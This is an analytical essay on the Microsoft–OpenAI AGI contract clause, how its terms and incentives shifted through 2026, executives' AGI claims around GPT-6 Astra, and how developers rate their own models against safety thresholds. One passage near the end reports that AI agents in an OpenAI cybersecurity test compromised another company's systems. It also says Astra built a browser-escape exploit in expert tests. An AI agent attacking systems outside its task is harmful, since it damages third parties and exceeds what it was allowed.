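The incentive grew as Microsoft acquired more rights. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a set of notes on the court record, lists further Microsoft investments of $2 billion in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and $750 million in late 2024. Each came with an agreement giving Microsoft exclusive cloud computing rights and rights to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. The notes describe these agreements together, so they don't show how much the rights grew with each one. But by October 2025 OpenAI was describing Microsoft's intellectual property rights as exclusive, which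 is much stronger than an option that OpenAI could decline to exercise. Once Microsoft had such rights, a finding of AGI may have been one of the few ways for OpenAI to keep a new system to itself.

### What Microsoft would have lost

Willison says the clause would have made Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void" once OpenAI achieved AGI. But the OpenAI wording that VentureBeat quotes excludes only the AGI system itself from the licences and other commercial terms, so Microsoft would apparently have kept its rights to every earlier model.

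On this narrower reading, a premature declaration would have cost Microsoft less at first than a true one. If OpenAI had declared a modestly improved model to be AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling one almost as good. The loss would have grown over the following years, since OpenAI would presumably have treated each better system that followed as AGI too.

The payments would have shrunk in a similar way. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI owed Microsoft $8 billion a year, as in the earlier example. If three quarters of its sales moved to the AGI system within a year, and it owed nothing on those, the payment would fall to $2 billion. It would reach zero only when customers stopped using the older models. The actual agreement may have treated payments differently, but the published wording supports a gradual loss at least as well as a sudden one.

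OpenAI still had a clear reason to declare early under these terms, because a finding by its own board would have removed its best product from Microsoft's licence and probably from the revenue share. Microsoft had a strong reason to want the declaration delayed, but the published wording gave it no apparent way to delay it.

### The 2023 profit test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had made an undisclosed agreement in 2023 on a second test. According to the summary that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive. The reporters relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, in which those profits came to about $100 billion. Press accounts call a system that passes this test "sufficient AGI".

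To pass, OpenAI would have needed to show only that its systems could earn $100 billion, not that they had, so the result depended heavily on a forecast. Suppose a system brings in $30 billion a year and costs $25 billion a year to run and improve. At a profit of $5 billion a year, it would take 20 years to reach the threshold. If $10 billion of the annual costs is spent on training its successors, and the forecast leaves that out, the profit rises to $15 billion a year and the system reaches the threshold in under seven years. The quoted summary includes no time limit and no rule about which costs to count, and nobody could show that a 20-year forecast was false on the day OpenAI made it.

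Even so, the test would have made a premature declaration harder. Microsoft's accountants could have checked the forecast against OpenAI's past earnings and the prices its customers were paying, but they would have had no comparable way to check a claim about "most economically valuable work". A laboratory with an impressive demonstration and few customers could plausibly have claimed to meet the Charter definition, but it would have struggled to defend a forecast of $100 billion.

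The threshold also makes sense as a protection for investors. OpenAI capped its early investors' returns, and the test tied AGI to those caps, so OpenAI could not have used a finding of AGI to shut Microsoft out until it could at least pay Microsoft in full. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI's nonprofit board writes investors a check for their capped return and says "bye". Under the reported test, OpenAI only had to be able to pay, so it could have ended the licences before paying.

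### $100 billion or $92 billion

Accounts of the Musk case give a lower figure, $92 billion, which covers Microsoft alone. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722* cites a January 2026 court order that put Microsoft's "target redemptions" at $20 billion for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for 2021 and $60 billion for 2023. These appear to be the amounts that would pay off Microsoft's claims on OpenAI's profits.

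Microsoft's $92 billion and the early investors' $100 billion could describe the same threshold. If Microsoft could receive $92 billion of the roughly $100 billion due to the group, the others would share about $8 billion. This is only an inference, since the notes don't connect Microsoft's $92 billion with the AGI test. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer instead used the figure as a valuation, saying at the trial that Microsoft's $13 billion investment had come to be worth $92 billion four years later. A stake's value can differ widely from its maximum payout, and Microsoft's whole stake was worth an estimated $135 billion by the time of the trial.

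The threshold would also depend on whose claims the test counted. The notes list a further target of $150 billion for Aestas, the company through which OpenAI's employees held their interests. If the test had included it, the threshold would have been at least $242 billion. The reported phrase "earliest investors" suggests that the parties left the employees out.

The threshold may also have risen over time. According to the same notes, the $60 billion target was to grow by 20% a year from January 2025. If the AGI test followed Microsoft's targets, Microsoft's share of the threshold would have risen from $92 billion to $104 billion in a year and, with compounding, to about $118 billion in two. OpenAI would then have had a reason to hurry, because the test would have become harder to pass each year. If the parties instead fixed the threshold when they signed, waiting would not have raised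 it.

### What Microsoft had to approve

Press accounts disagree about whether Microsoft had to approve a finding of sufficient AGI or only the method OpenAI used to estimate the profits. The difference determines whether OpenAI could have used the clause against Microsoft's wishes.

If Microsoft had to approve a finding of AGI, it could veto a decision that would cost it money. It would have refused for as long as it could, however capable the system was. OpenAI could have challenged the refusal in court as unreasonable, but only if the contract required Microsoft to be reasonable. The main danger would then have been Microsoft blocking a declaration after the system had passed the test, rather than OpenAI declaring AGI too early.

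The power to approve only the method is weaker and fairer than the power to approve the result. The parties would have argued about costs and time limits before either knew the result, much as with a prespecified test. Once Microsoft had accepted a method, it could not have rejected a result it disliked. It could still have refused every method OpenAI proposed, unless the contract set a deadline or sent such disputes to a third party.

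On either account, OpenAI still wanted an early finding that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft wanted a late one. But the profit test and the need for approval made it much less likely that OpenAI could get an early finding by a vote of its own board, so threatening to declare AGI gave it less leverage in negotiations.

### The October 2025 terms

In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it and OpenAI had signed a non-binding memorandum on the next phase of their partnership. The companies published the terms of the definitive agreement on October 28, and it stayed in that form for one day short of six months. The table shows when each of Microsoft's main rights would have ended under the October terms, and what the companies published about the same right in April 2026.

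| Microsoft's position | When it ended under the October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI | Ends after 2030, or earlier at a total cap |
| Access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned |
| Licence to models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI | After 2032 |
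| Exclusive intellectual property rights | At AGI | Licence now non-exclusive |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models to developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | At AGI | OpenAI can use any cloud |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft builds AGI with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |

The biggest change was that the October terms extended Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The clause had excluded AGI from the licence since 2019. OpenAI could no longer withhold a system from Microsoft by declaring it AGI, but it might have tried to restrict Microsoft's use of the system through the guardrails, since the OpenAI announcement leaves open who would judge what was appropriate.

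If a declaration of AGI was verified, Microsoft did stand to lose its access to what the companies called research IP, the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models. Research IP included models that OpenAI meant only for research or internal use. Microsoft would have kept model architectures, weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the code for running and adapting models, so it could have gone on running OpenAI's released models.

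For OpenAI, the money was probably the stronger incentive. The only end date the published terms gave for the revenue share was the panel's verification of AGI, so without it OpenAI might have had to pay indefinitely. On the same invented figures, every three months of delay would have cost OpenAI $2 billion. The companies also said OpenAI would make the payments "over a longer period of time", but did not explain what would happen to amounts still unpaid when the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI no longer owed those amounts, spreading out the payments would have made verification more valuable to it. If it still owed them, verification would have saved it only the share of later revenue.

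This financial consequence is broader than the one in OpenAI's 2023 description, which excluded only the AGI system from the commercial terms. The October agreement therefore reduced what Microsoft could lose from a finding of AGI, but it may have increased how much money OpenAI could save.

Microsoft also came to depend less on whether AGI was declared. It gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, with no published condition tied to AGI. At $8 billion a year, the revenue share would take more than 31 years to bring in as much, though it costs Microsoft very little to collect, while the Azure sales require it to build and run data centers.

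A declaration would also have benefited Microsoft by lifting the limits on how much computing power it could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property. But those limits were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so lifting them was probably worth much less to Microsoft than the payments it would lose. Overall, the terms gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to resist, with the panel in between.

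### What the companies left out about the panel

The announcement describes the panel's role in one sentence. The companies did not publish the members' names, how many there would be, or who would appoint them. They also did not publish the definition of AGI the panel would apply, a standard of proof, a deadline, or a procedure for a party to dispute the result.

Without the definition, it is hard to tell even what expertise the panel members should have had. A panel would need experts in AI testing and labor to apply the Charter definition, and accountants to judge whether a system could generate $100 billion in profits, the test from 2023. It is unclear from the announcement whether the profit test still applies.

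The standard of proof could have decided a close case. Suppose the members thought it 60% likely that a system met the definition. They would verify the declaration under a "more likely than not" standard but reject it if they had to be nearly certain. OpenAI would have preferred the lower standard and Microsoft the higher one.

It is also unclear what the panel was to do when it "verified" a declaration. It might have reached its own view of the evidence, or it might have asked only whether OpenAI's finding was reasonable, as courts often do when they review the decisions of public agencies. The Charter's definition is so loose that many findings could be reasonable even though few would be certainly right. A panel that tested only for reasonableness would therefore have approved most declarations that weren't absurd, and OpenAI would have kept much of the power it seemed to have given up.

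The summary is also imprecise about timing. Some terms were to change when the panel verified AGI, others when OpenAI declared it, and the exclusive rights lasted "until" AGI. If the panel took six months to verify a declaration, the limits on Microsoft's computing power would apparently have ended six months before the payments did. If the panel instead rejected the declaration, the limits would presumably have had to be restored. These differences would have had financial consequences, but they may only reflect careless drafting in the announcement, and the agreement itself may resolve them.

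OpenAI and Microsoft addressed the clause once more before they changed the terms again, in a joint statement on February 27, 2026. OpenAI was announcing new funding and partners that day, and the companies said that nothing in those announcements altered the terms they had published in October. Willison quotes the statement's line on the clause: "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." This is good evidence that the clause was still in force that day and that the new investors had not obtained a different one. The statement did not give the definition. When the 2019 contract became public during the trial, outsiders learned the original wording, but not whether the panel would have used it.

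### The April 2026 amendment

The new terms came two months later, on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026). The most important one here is that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped at an amount the companies did not publish. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they ship first on Azure in most cases.

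OpenAI exchanged the chance to end its payments early for a definite end to them. Whether this was a good exchange depends on when a panel would have verified AGI. At the same invented $8 billion a year, OpenAI would pay about $37 billion under the new terms from May 2026 to the end of 2030, or less if it reached the cap first. If a panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have paid about $13 billion under the old terms. If no panel would have verified it before 2031, the new terms are cheaper.

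The amendment doesn't show that OpenAI thought a verified finding was unlikely soon. OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors, and it may have been willing to pay a lot for that. It might also have preferred a known cost to an uncertain one, especially if it couldn't predict how a panel would read the definition. The exchange does fit the earlier model, in which a partner buys out a right to declare. But Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence in the same amendment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price was for the AGI clause.

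A finding of AGI no longer affects the payments between the two companies. Microsoft's income depends on OpenAI's revenue until the end of 2030 or until it reaches the cap, and accountants can check both conditions.

### Whether the whole clause is dead

*Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, a news report from the time of the amendment, treats the clause as officially dropped. Willison more cautiously infers the same, "as far as I can tell", from the phrase about technology progress. The companies did not announce it explicitly, and the text they both published never uses the term AGI.

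The inference is sound for most of the clause. The phrase about technology progress removes the revenue trigger. The exclusive rights that were to last until AGI are also gone, because the licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can use any cloud. The licence to models and products had already stopped depending on AGI in October 2025.

The companies published nothing about how the April amendment treats research methods, however. Under the October terms, Microsoft had access to them until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The amendment may have ended that access, made it permanent or left the old rule in place. If the old rule survives, the panel presumably does too, and OpenAI could still end Microsoft's access to its unreleased work by declaring AGI and having the panel agree. It is also unclear what happened to the limits on computing power for Microsoft's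 own AGI projects, which OpenAI's declaration was to lift.

The best evidence that no AGI provision survives is Brockman's remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that no contractual trigger remained. As OpenAI's president, he should know, but he was briefly answering a question and could easily have passed over a minor right to see research methods. Payments between the two companies very likely no longer depend on AGI, though it is somewhat less certain that nothing else does. If the right to see research methods is still in force, OpenAI has a small reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft has a small reason to object. Both reasons disappear after 2030.

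## Reported conduct: how OpenAI spoke of AGI before and after the trigger was removed

For most of the life of its agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI, so we might expect its executives to have looked for ways to get one. Recordings and press briefings leave little doubt about what Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said in public, but outsiders depend on unnamed sources for what executives discussed in private. Those sources often spoke to reporters during negotiations in which both companies had reasons to leak.

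### The coding agent

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent, an AI system that writes software with little supervision. Landymore, summarizing the report in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, wrote that the agent would have had to surpass an advanced human programmer. The Journal's sources also said Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI.

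This would have required a generous reading of OpenAI's definition. Programming is one occupation, and a system that beat every programmer might still be unable to do most other paid work. OpenAI could have replied that a good enough programmer can write software that does other people's jobs. A court would then have had to decide whether a machine that can write accounting software outperforms accountants. A coding agent had a better chance of passing the profit test from 2023, since companies pay a lot for software. (Landymore gives that threshold as roughly $92 billion, citing The Information, which supports the guess that it followed Microsoft's own claims on OpenAI's profits.)

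Even if the report is accurate, it is only modest evidence that OpenAI intended to declare AGI early. Executives discuss many options they never use, and a company with a right worth billions of dollars would be careless not to consider how to exercise it. The report does suggest that executives considered an interpretation of AGI that suited a product they could build soon. It is unclear how many people the report relies on. Landymore credits the Journal's sources, while Windows Central's *OpenAI may prematurely declare AGI to cut ties with Microsoft* credits The Information, and the Journal and The Information may have spoken to the same few people.

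The timing is another reason for caution. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a for-profit company, and Landymore writes that it could have lost $20 billion in funding if it didn't. Microsoft refused to approve the change unless it kept access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. A news story that OpenAI might declare AGI would have made OpenAI's threat more credible, but it would also have helped Microsoft by making OpenAI look like an untrustworthy partner. We don't know who talked to the reporters, so we can't tell which way to correct for any bias.

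### What Microsoft thought of the clause

On a podcast in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". His criticism is fair, and his company had the most to lose from self-certification. Some OpenAI officials were reportedly stunned, because Altman had once described Nadella as an AGI believer.

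A year later, according to Gizmodo, Nadella told Forbes that he didn't think "we are anywhere close" to AGI and that "it's not about Sam or me declaring it". By then a panel had to verify any declaration, but only OpenAI could make one, so Sam Altman still had a role.

The claim that Microsoft feared a declaration in bad faith has weaker support. Landymore writes only that it "seems" Microsoft was worried, and that the company could sue but might face a long legal battle. Windows Central repeats the worry as fact. Neither names anyone at Microsoft who expressed it. The Journal's sources did say that some Microsoft executives had never wanted the clause, which they considered "arbitrary and unenforceable", and that Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because the company was so far behind in AI.

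Microsoft's executives had less reason to fear the clause if they really thought it was unenforceable, but even a declaration that eventually failed in court could have left Microsoft unsure for years whether it could sell OpenAI's newest models. The terms Microsoft obtained in October 2025 are better evidence of its concern. They included a panel to check declarations and a licence that covered models developed after AGI. A company that was sure no declaration could succeed would have had little reason to bargain for either.

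### The "Five Levels" paper

A dispute over an unpublished OpenAI paper bears more directly on whether the clause affected the company's own research. WIRED reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had held back the paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", and described a version from September 2024.

The paper proposed a five-step scale for AI systems. A Level 1 system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A Level 2 system handles more complex requests, including some that would take a trained expert about an hour. The researchers placed many of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and thought some were approaching Level 2. They chose not to give a single definition of AGI because they considered the term too vague and binary. They didn't predict when AI would reach the higher levels, but they discussed how each level might affect work, education, science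 and politics.

Sources told WIRED that the paper could have complicated a later declaration of AGI, and that the Microsoft partnership was among the reasons for holding it back. The contract required a yes-or-no answer on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but the company's own researchers argued in the paper that no such answer existed. If OpenAI had then declared AGI with a model its researchers had placed on the first or second of five steps, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted the paper in court.

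OpenAI denied holding back the ideas to protect the partnership. It described the five levels as an early attempt at classification rather than a scientific paper. Another of WIRED's sources said the paper didn't meet OpenAI's technical standards for publication.

The technical explanation is plausible. "At least as well as a beginner" is about as hard to measure as "most economically valuable work", and the version WIRED described was more a set of terms than a test. OpenAI also published GDPval, its test of how well models do paid tasks, while the clause was still in force. A company determined to avoid any measurement that might be used against it probably wouldn't have done that, although GDPval has no pass mark for AGI and so couldn't directly contradict a declaration.

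Holding back the paper also concealed less than it might seem, because Bloomberg had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale and that executives placed the company at the first level, close to the second. Microsoft could have quoted that report too, but a news account of a staff meeting would have been weaker evidence than a paper signed by OpenAI's researchers.

On the other hand, OpenAI has published many non-scientific documents, including the Charter, so it could have released the levels as an essay even if they lacked rigor. Both explanations could be true. Few people would defend a paper with weak methods and awkward implications, and those who worked on it might honestly disagree about which problem was decisive. WIRED's report is fairly good evidence that some people at OpenAI thought the clause influenced what the company published, but it doesn't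 establish that they were right.

### Claims made while the clause was in force

In public, Altman alternated between dismissing the term AGI and claiming to have built it. In August 2025 he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Tech Trenches. The podcast remark from late 2025 that Reuters reported sounds less like a claim in the fuller version given by Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, where he seems to be trying to end an argument about a word. Altman proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", added "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and described a fuzzy period in which some people think it exists and others don't. He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he suggested defining as a system that could do a better job as US president or head of a large company than any person, even one assisted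 by AI.

In February 2026 Sam Altman went further, telling Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a copy of an item from The Verge, adds that he thought AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". He also told an audience in New Delhi that month that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

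The February retraction is odd behavior for someone preparing to declare AGI early. Altman's remark about the missing breakthroughs gave Microsoft better evidence against a declaration than it had before the interview, and Microsoft could have cited it if OpenAI had gone to the panel that spring. A lawyer may have asked him to withdraw the original claim, or he may have exaggerated and thought better of it.

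Brockman was more precise. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that, in an interview from early April 2026 or shortly before, he said of AGI that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected it within the next couple of years. His rough criterion was that AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though its abilities would remain uneven. Kantrowitz's transcript, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI could see a path to "much better models coming this year". He made these statements a few weeks before the company gave up the trigger on its payments.

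### Brockman at the Astra launch

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, citing The Verge, quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". He also said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model".

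Brockman hedged these remarks carefully. He spoke for himself, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and let his listeners apply their own definitions. Asked about a formal declaration, he said that the contractual trigger was gone and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes. Altman had used "spiritual" in February to withdraw a claim, whereas Brockman used it to explain what kind of claim he was making.

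Press coverage dropped some of the hedging. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brockman leaving the question "up to the reader", but its headline reports him saying that AGI has arrived. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributes to OpenAI itself the view that Astra probably marks the onset of AGI, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that the company isn't officially calling Astra AGI. Horne's account fits the documents better. Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by calling Astra the world's most intelligent and best-aligned model.

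OpenAI also left out a score for GDPval, the test of its own that comes closest to its definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that the launch materials had no GDPval score, and Tech Trenches couldn't find one in the system card, the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, such as preferring a newer test. But it published many other scores, so outsiders have some reason to suspect that the missing one was less impressive.

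Altman had told the *Sources* podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he was inclined to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) dates the interview to a few days before the launch, so OpenAI's chief executive dismissed the term in the same week that its president used it to promote a product. The two positions are compatible if Altman sees AGI as a marketing term.

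### How outside researchers replied

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would eat his hat if researchers couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh was applying the demanding standard that AGI must match all human cognitive abilities. Astra could fail that standard and still meet OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work, because few jobs consist of tasks that eight-year-olds find easy.

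Johnson's objection also applies to OpenAI's definition. She argued that "economically valuable" involves a value judgment, and that OpenAI's other description of AGI, as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", is hard to measure too. She doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI, because nobody has a definition stable enough to judge it by. But that argument applies equally to anyone who is confident that Astra isn't AGI, so it is mainly an objection to announcing AGI at all.

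Astra did very well on a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, which praised the model but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticized OpenAI for quietly revising several published figures after the launch and suspected it of rerunning tests in search of the best scores. If they are right, a panel shouldn't rely on figures that the firm can keep editing.

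Some people were skeptical, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, and Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman months before Astra that AGI already existed. He was using a much lower bar then. R&D World reports that he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

### Did the trigger make the difference?

Brockman's claim came 129 days after the amendment that separated OpenAI's payments from its technology. Tech Trenches emphasizes this interval but declines to infer a motive from it. The main public remarks by the two executives were these:

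| When | Speaker | Remark | AGI trigger on payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Altman | AGI is "not a super useful term" | In force |
| Late 2025 | Altman | "okay, fine, we built AGIs" | In force |
| February 2026 | Altman | "we basically have built AGI", withdrawn within days | In force |
| By early April 2026 | Brockman | "70 to 80% there" | In force |
| July 2026 | Altman | AGI is very close | Removed |
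| Days before the Astra launch | Altman | AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term" | Removed |
| September 3, 2026 | Brockman | "For me personally, I do think we're there" | Removed |

Altman's remarks hardly changed. He dismissed the term "AGI" both before and after the amendment, and his strongest claims to have built AGI came before it. Only Brockman's remarks became clearly bolder, so the evidence that OpenAI spoke differently afterward consists largely of two remarks by one person.

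Removing the trigger could explain that change. While the trigger was in force, Microsoft could have quoted a careless remark about AGI in a dispute, or an investor might have taken the remark for the start of one. Afterwards, an executive could say much the same thing without legal consequences. This explanation predicts more claims after April 2026, even if the models had stayed the same, and fewer retractions. Brockman's answer to the question about a formal declaration gives it some support, because it shows he knew that the term "AGI" had lost its contractual force. But a reporter had raised the subject, so we can't infer that he would have kept quiet if the trigger had still been in force.

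The timing of OpenAI's claims about AGI gives this explanation little support, because a financial theory could account for more claims before the trigger was removed or more after. OpenAI would have saved money from a finding of AGI only while the trigger was in force, so a simple version of the theory predicts more claims before April 2026. The theory predicts the opposite only if we also assume, reasonably, that a formal finding was valuable but informal talk about it was risky.

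A stronger model could also explain the change. If so, Brockman would have said the same thing had the clause survived, and his claims should follow the models' abilities and cluster around launches. His criterion in the spring, almost any intellectual task on a computer, is close to what OpenAI advertised in September, when it presented Astra as a model that could operate a computer much as a person does, so he didn't obviously invent a new standard. Altman's remarks in July also fit this explanation. He still described AGI as very close and the earlier GPT-5.6 as near the threshold after the trigger was gone, according to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. If only the trigger had been holding him back, he could have claimed AGI then.

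The evidence that Astra was a big enough improvement is mixed. Franzen reports that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said the jump in capabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was larger than the previous one, but Clark was relying on the company's internal tests. Live Science cites an independent index on which Astra only equalled Sol. Brockman had expected AGI to take up to a couple of years but was satisfied after about five months. Either progress was faster than he had expected or his standard had become easier to meet.

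The planned sale of shares gives a third possible reason. OpenAI had confirmed a confidential filing for a public offering in June, according to Tech Trenches, and Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* reported in July that it was preparing to list later in the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* called Brockman's remark a declaration by an interested party "at a moment when the declaration is worth money" and gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. If talk of an AGI era raised that valuation by 1%, shareholders would gain about $8.5 billion, more than the $8 billion a year assumed earlier for the payments to Microsoft. Nobody has shown that such talk raised the valuation.

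If the offering was the main reason, executives should make bold claims when investors are watching and be more cautious in documents that carry legal liability for the company. Brockman's "for me personally" fits this pattern well, but Altman's dismissal of AGI fits it badly. In July, though, Altman had told the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a grander claim than anything Brockman said. The prospectus will be a useful test, because OpenAI would risk much more by telling investors there that it has built AGI than it did by saying so at a press briefing.

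Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes the comparison harder still. Opening arguments began on April 28, the day after the amendment, and OpenAI's interpretation of AGI was central to his allegations, according to Mint's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles*. Executives therefore had a reason to avoid claiming AGI during the trial. Any silence in the weeks after the amendment might reflect the trial, even if the end of the trigger had made them freer to speak.

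All these explanations are consistent with a bold claim in September 2026, so we can't use such a claim to choose between them. To isolate the effect of the trigger, we would need a model as strong as Astra launched while the clause was still in force, or a similar company that was about to sell shares but had never signed such a clause. Huang is a very rough comparison. He had no known contract that depended on AGI, and he claimed AGI had arrived both before and after the amendment, so commercial enthusiasm can produce such claims without a trigger. But Huang sells chips and has little to lose by being wrong about AGI.

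Most likely, Astra and the coming share sale gave Brockman reasons to speak, and the end of the trigger removed a reason to be careful. It is hard to tell how much each mattered. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that OpenAI waited for the amendment so that it could announce AGI, since Altman had already come close to announcing it twice.

### The missing declaration

There is no public record that OpenAI formally declared AGI before or after the amendment. The lack of a declaration before the amendment is moderately informative, because it shows that the board did not declare AGI at the first profitable opportunity. The clause was in force in some form for nearly seven years, and OpenAI didn't use it even in 2025, when relations with Microsoft were so bad that OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust complaint against it.

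The lack of a declaration doesn't show that honesty restrained the board. OpenAI may have judged that Microsoft or the panel would block a premature declaration, or that the threat of a declaration was worth more than making one. The lack of a declaration also doesn't show that no system met the definition.

After April 2026 the lack of a declaration tells us almost nothing, because OpenAI no longer had payments to escape by making one.

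The timing of the amendment is more revealing. Under the old terms, a panel that agreed with Brockman in September could have ended the payments to Microsoft. OpenAI gave up that possibility in April, shortly after he said that much better models were coming that year. Its executives may have valued what they got in return more highly, or they may have doubted that independent experts would accept the kind of claim Brockman went on to make.

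## Observation: how AI developers judge their own safety thresholds

No AI company is known to have formally declared AGI, but several regularly make a similar judgment about how dangerous their models are. A developer lists dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and states which safeguards a model with each capability would need. It then tests its new models and decides for itself whether any has crossed one of these capability thresholds.

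The safeguards cost money, slow down releases and irritate customers, so the developer has much the same incentives as a firm whose duties begin at AGI. If the declaration model is right, the developer should conclude late, or never, that it has crossed its thresholds.

### Findings against the developer's interest

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but applied the safeguards for a High model anyway.

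According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, had tested the agent's biological abilities, but OpenAI made the classification. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. NTI praised OpenAI for acting without proof, so we can't infer from its approval whether the agent was dangerous.

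OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra was more burdensome for the company. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on September 1. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

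OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. For example, a long task that a customer's software was running with Astra might stop partway through.

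These drawbacks were real but limited. OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it released Astra two days after confirming that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the effect on its research. In the week after the August announcement, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work it analyzed. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

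OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to be candid. A "Critical" rating is a warning, but customers can also take it as a sign that the model is extremely capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Earlier that summer, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. After that, few people would have believed a claim that OpenAI's next model was well below the threshold.

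### The survey of sixteen

Anthropic reached the opposite judgment about Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. A model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic had automated tests meant to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Since a model can pass the tests and still be unable to do the job, the results no longer settled whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that it relied mainly on a survey of its staff instead.

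Sixteen members of Anthropic's technical staff took part in the survey. Earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of the models, but Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance in this one because, it reasoned, heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It conceded that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well.

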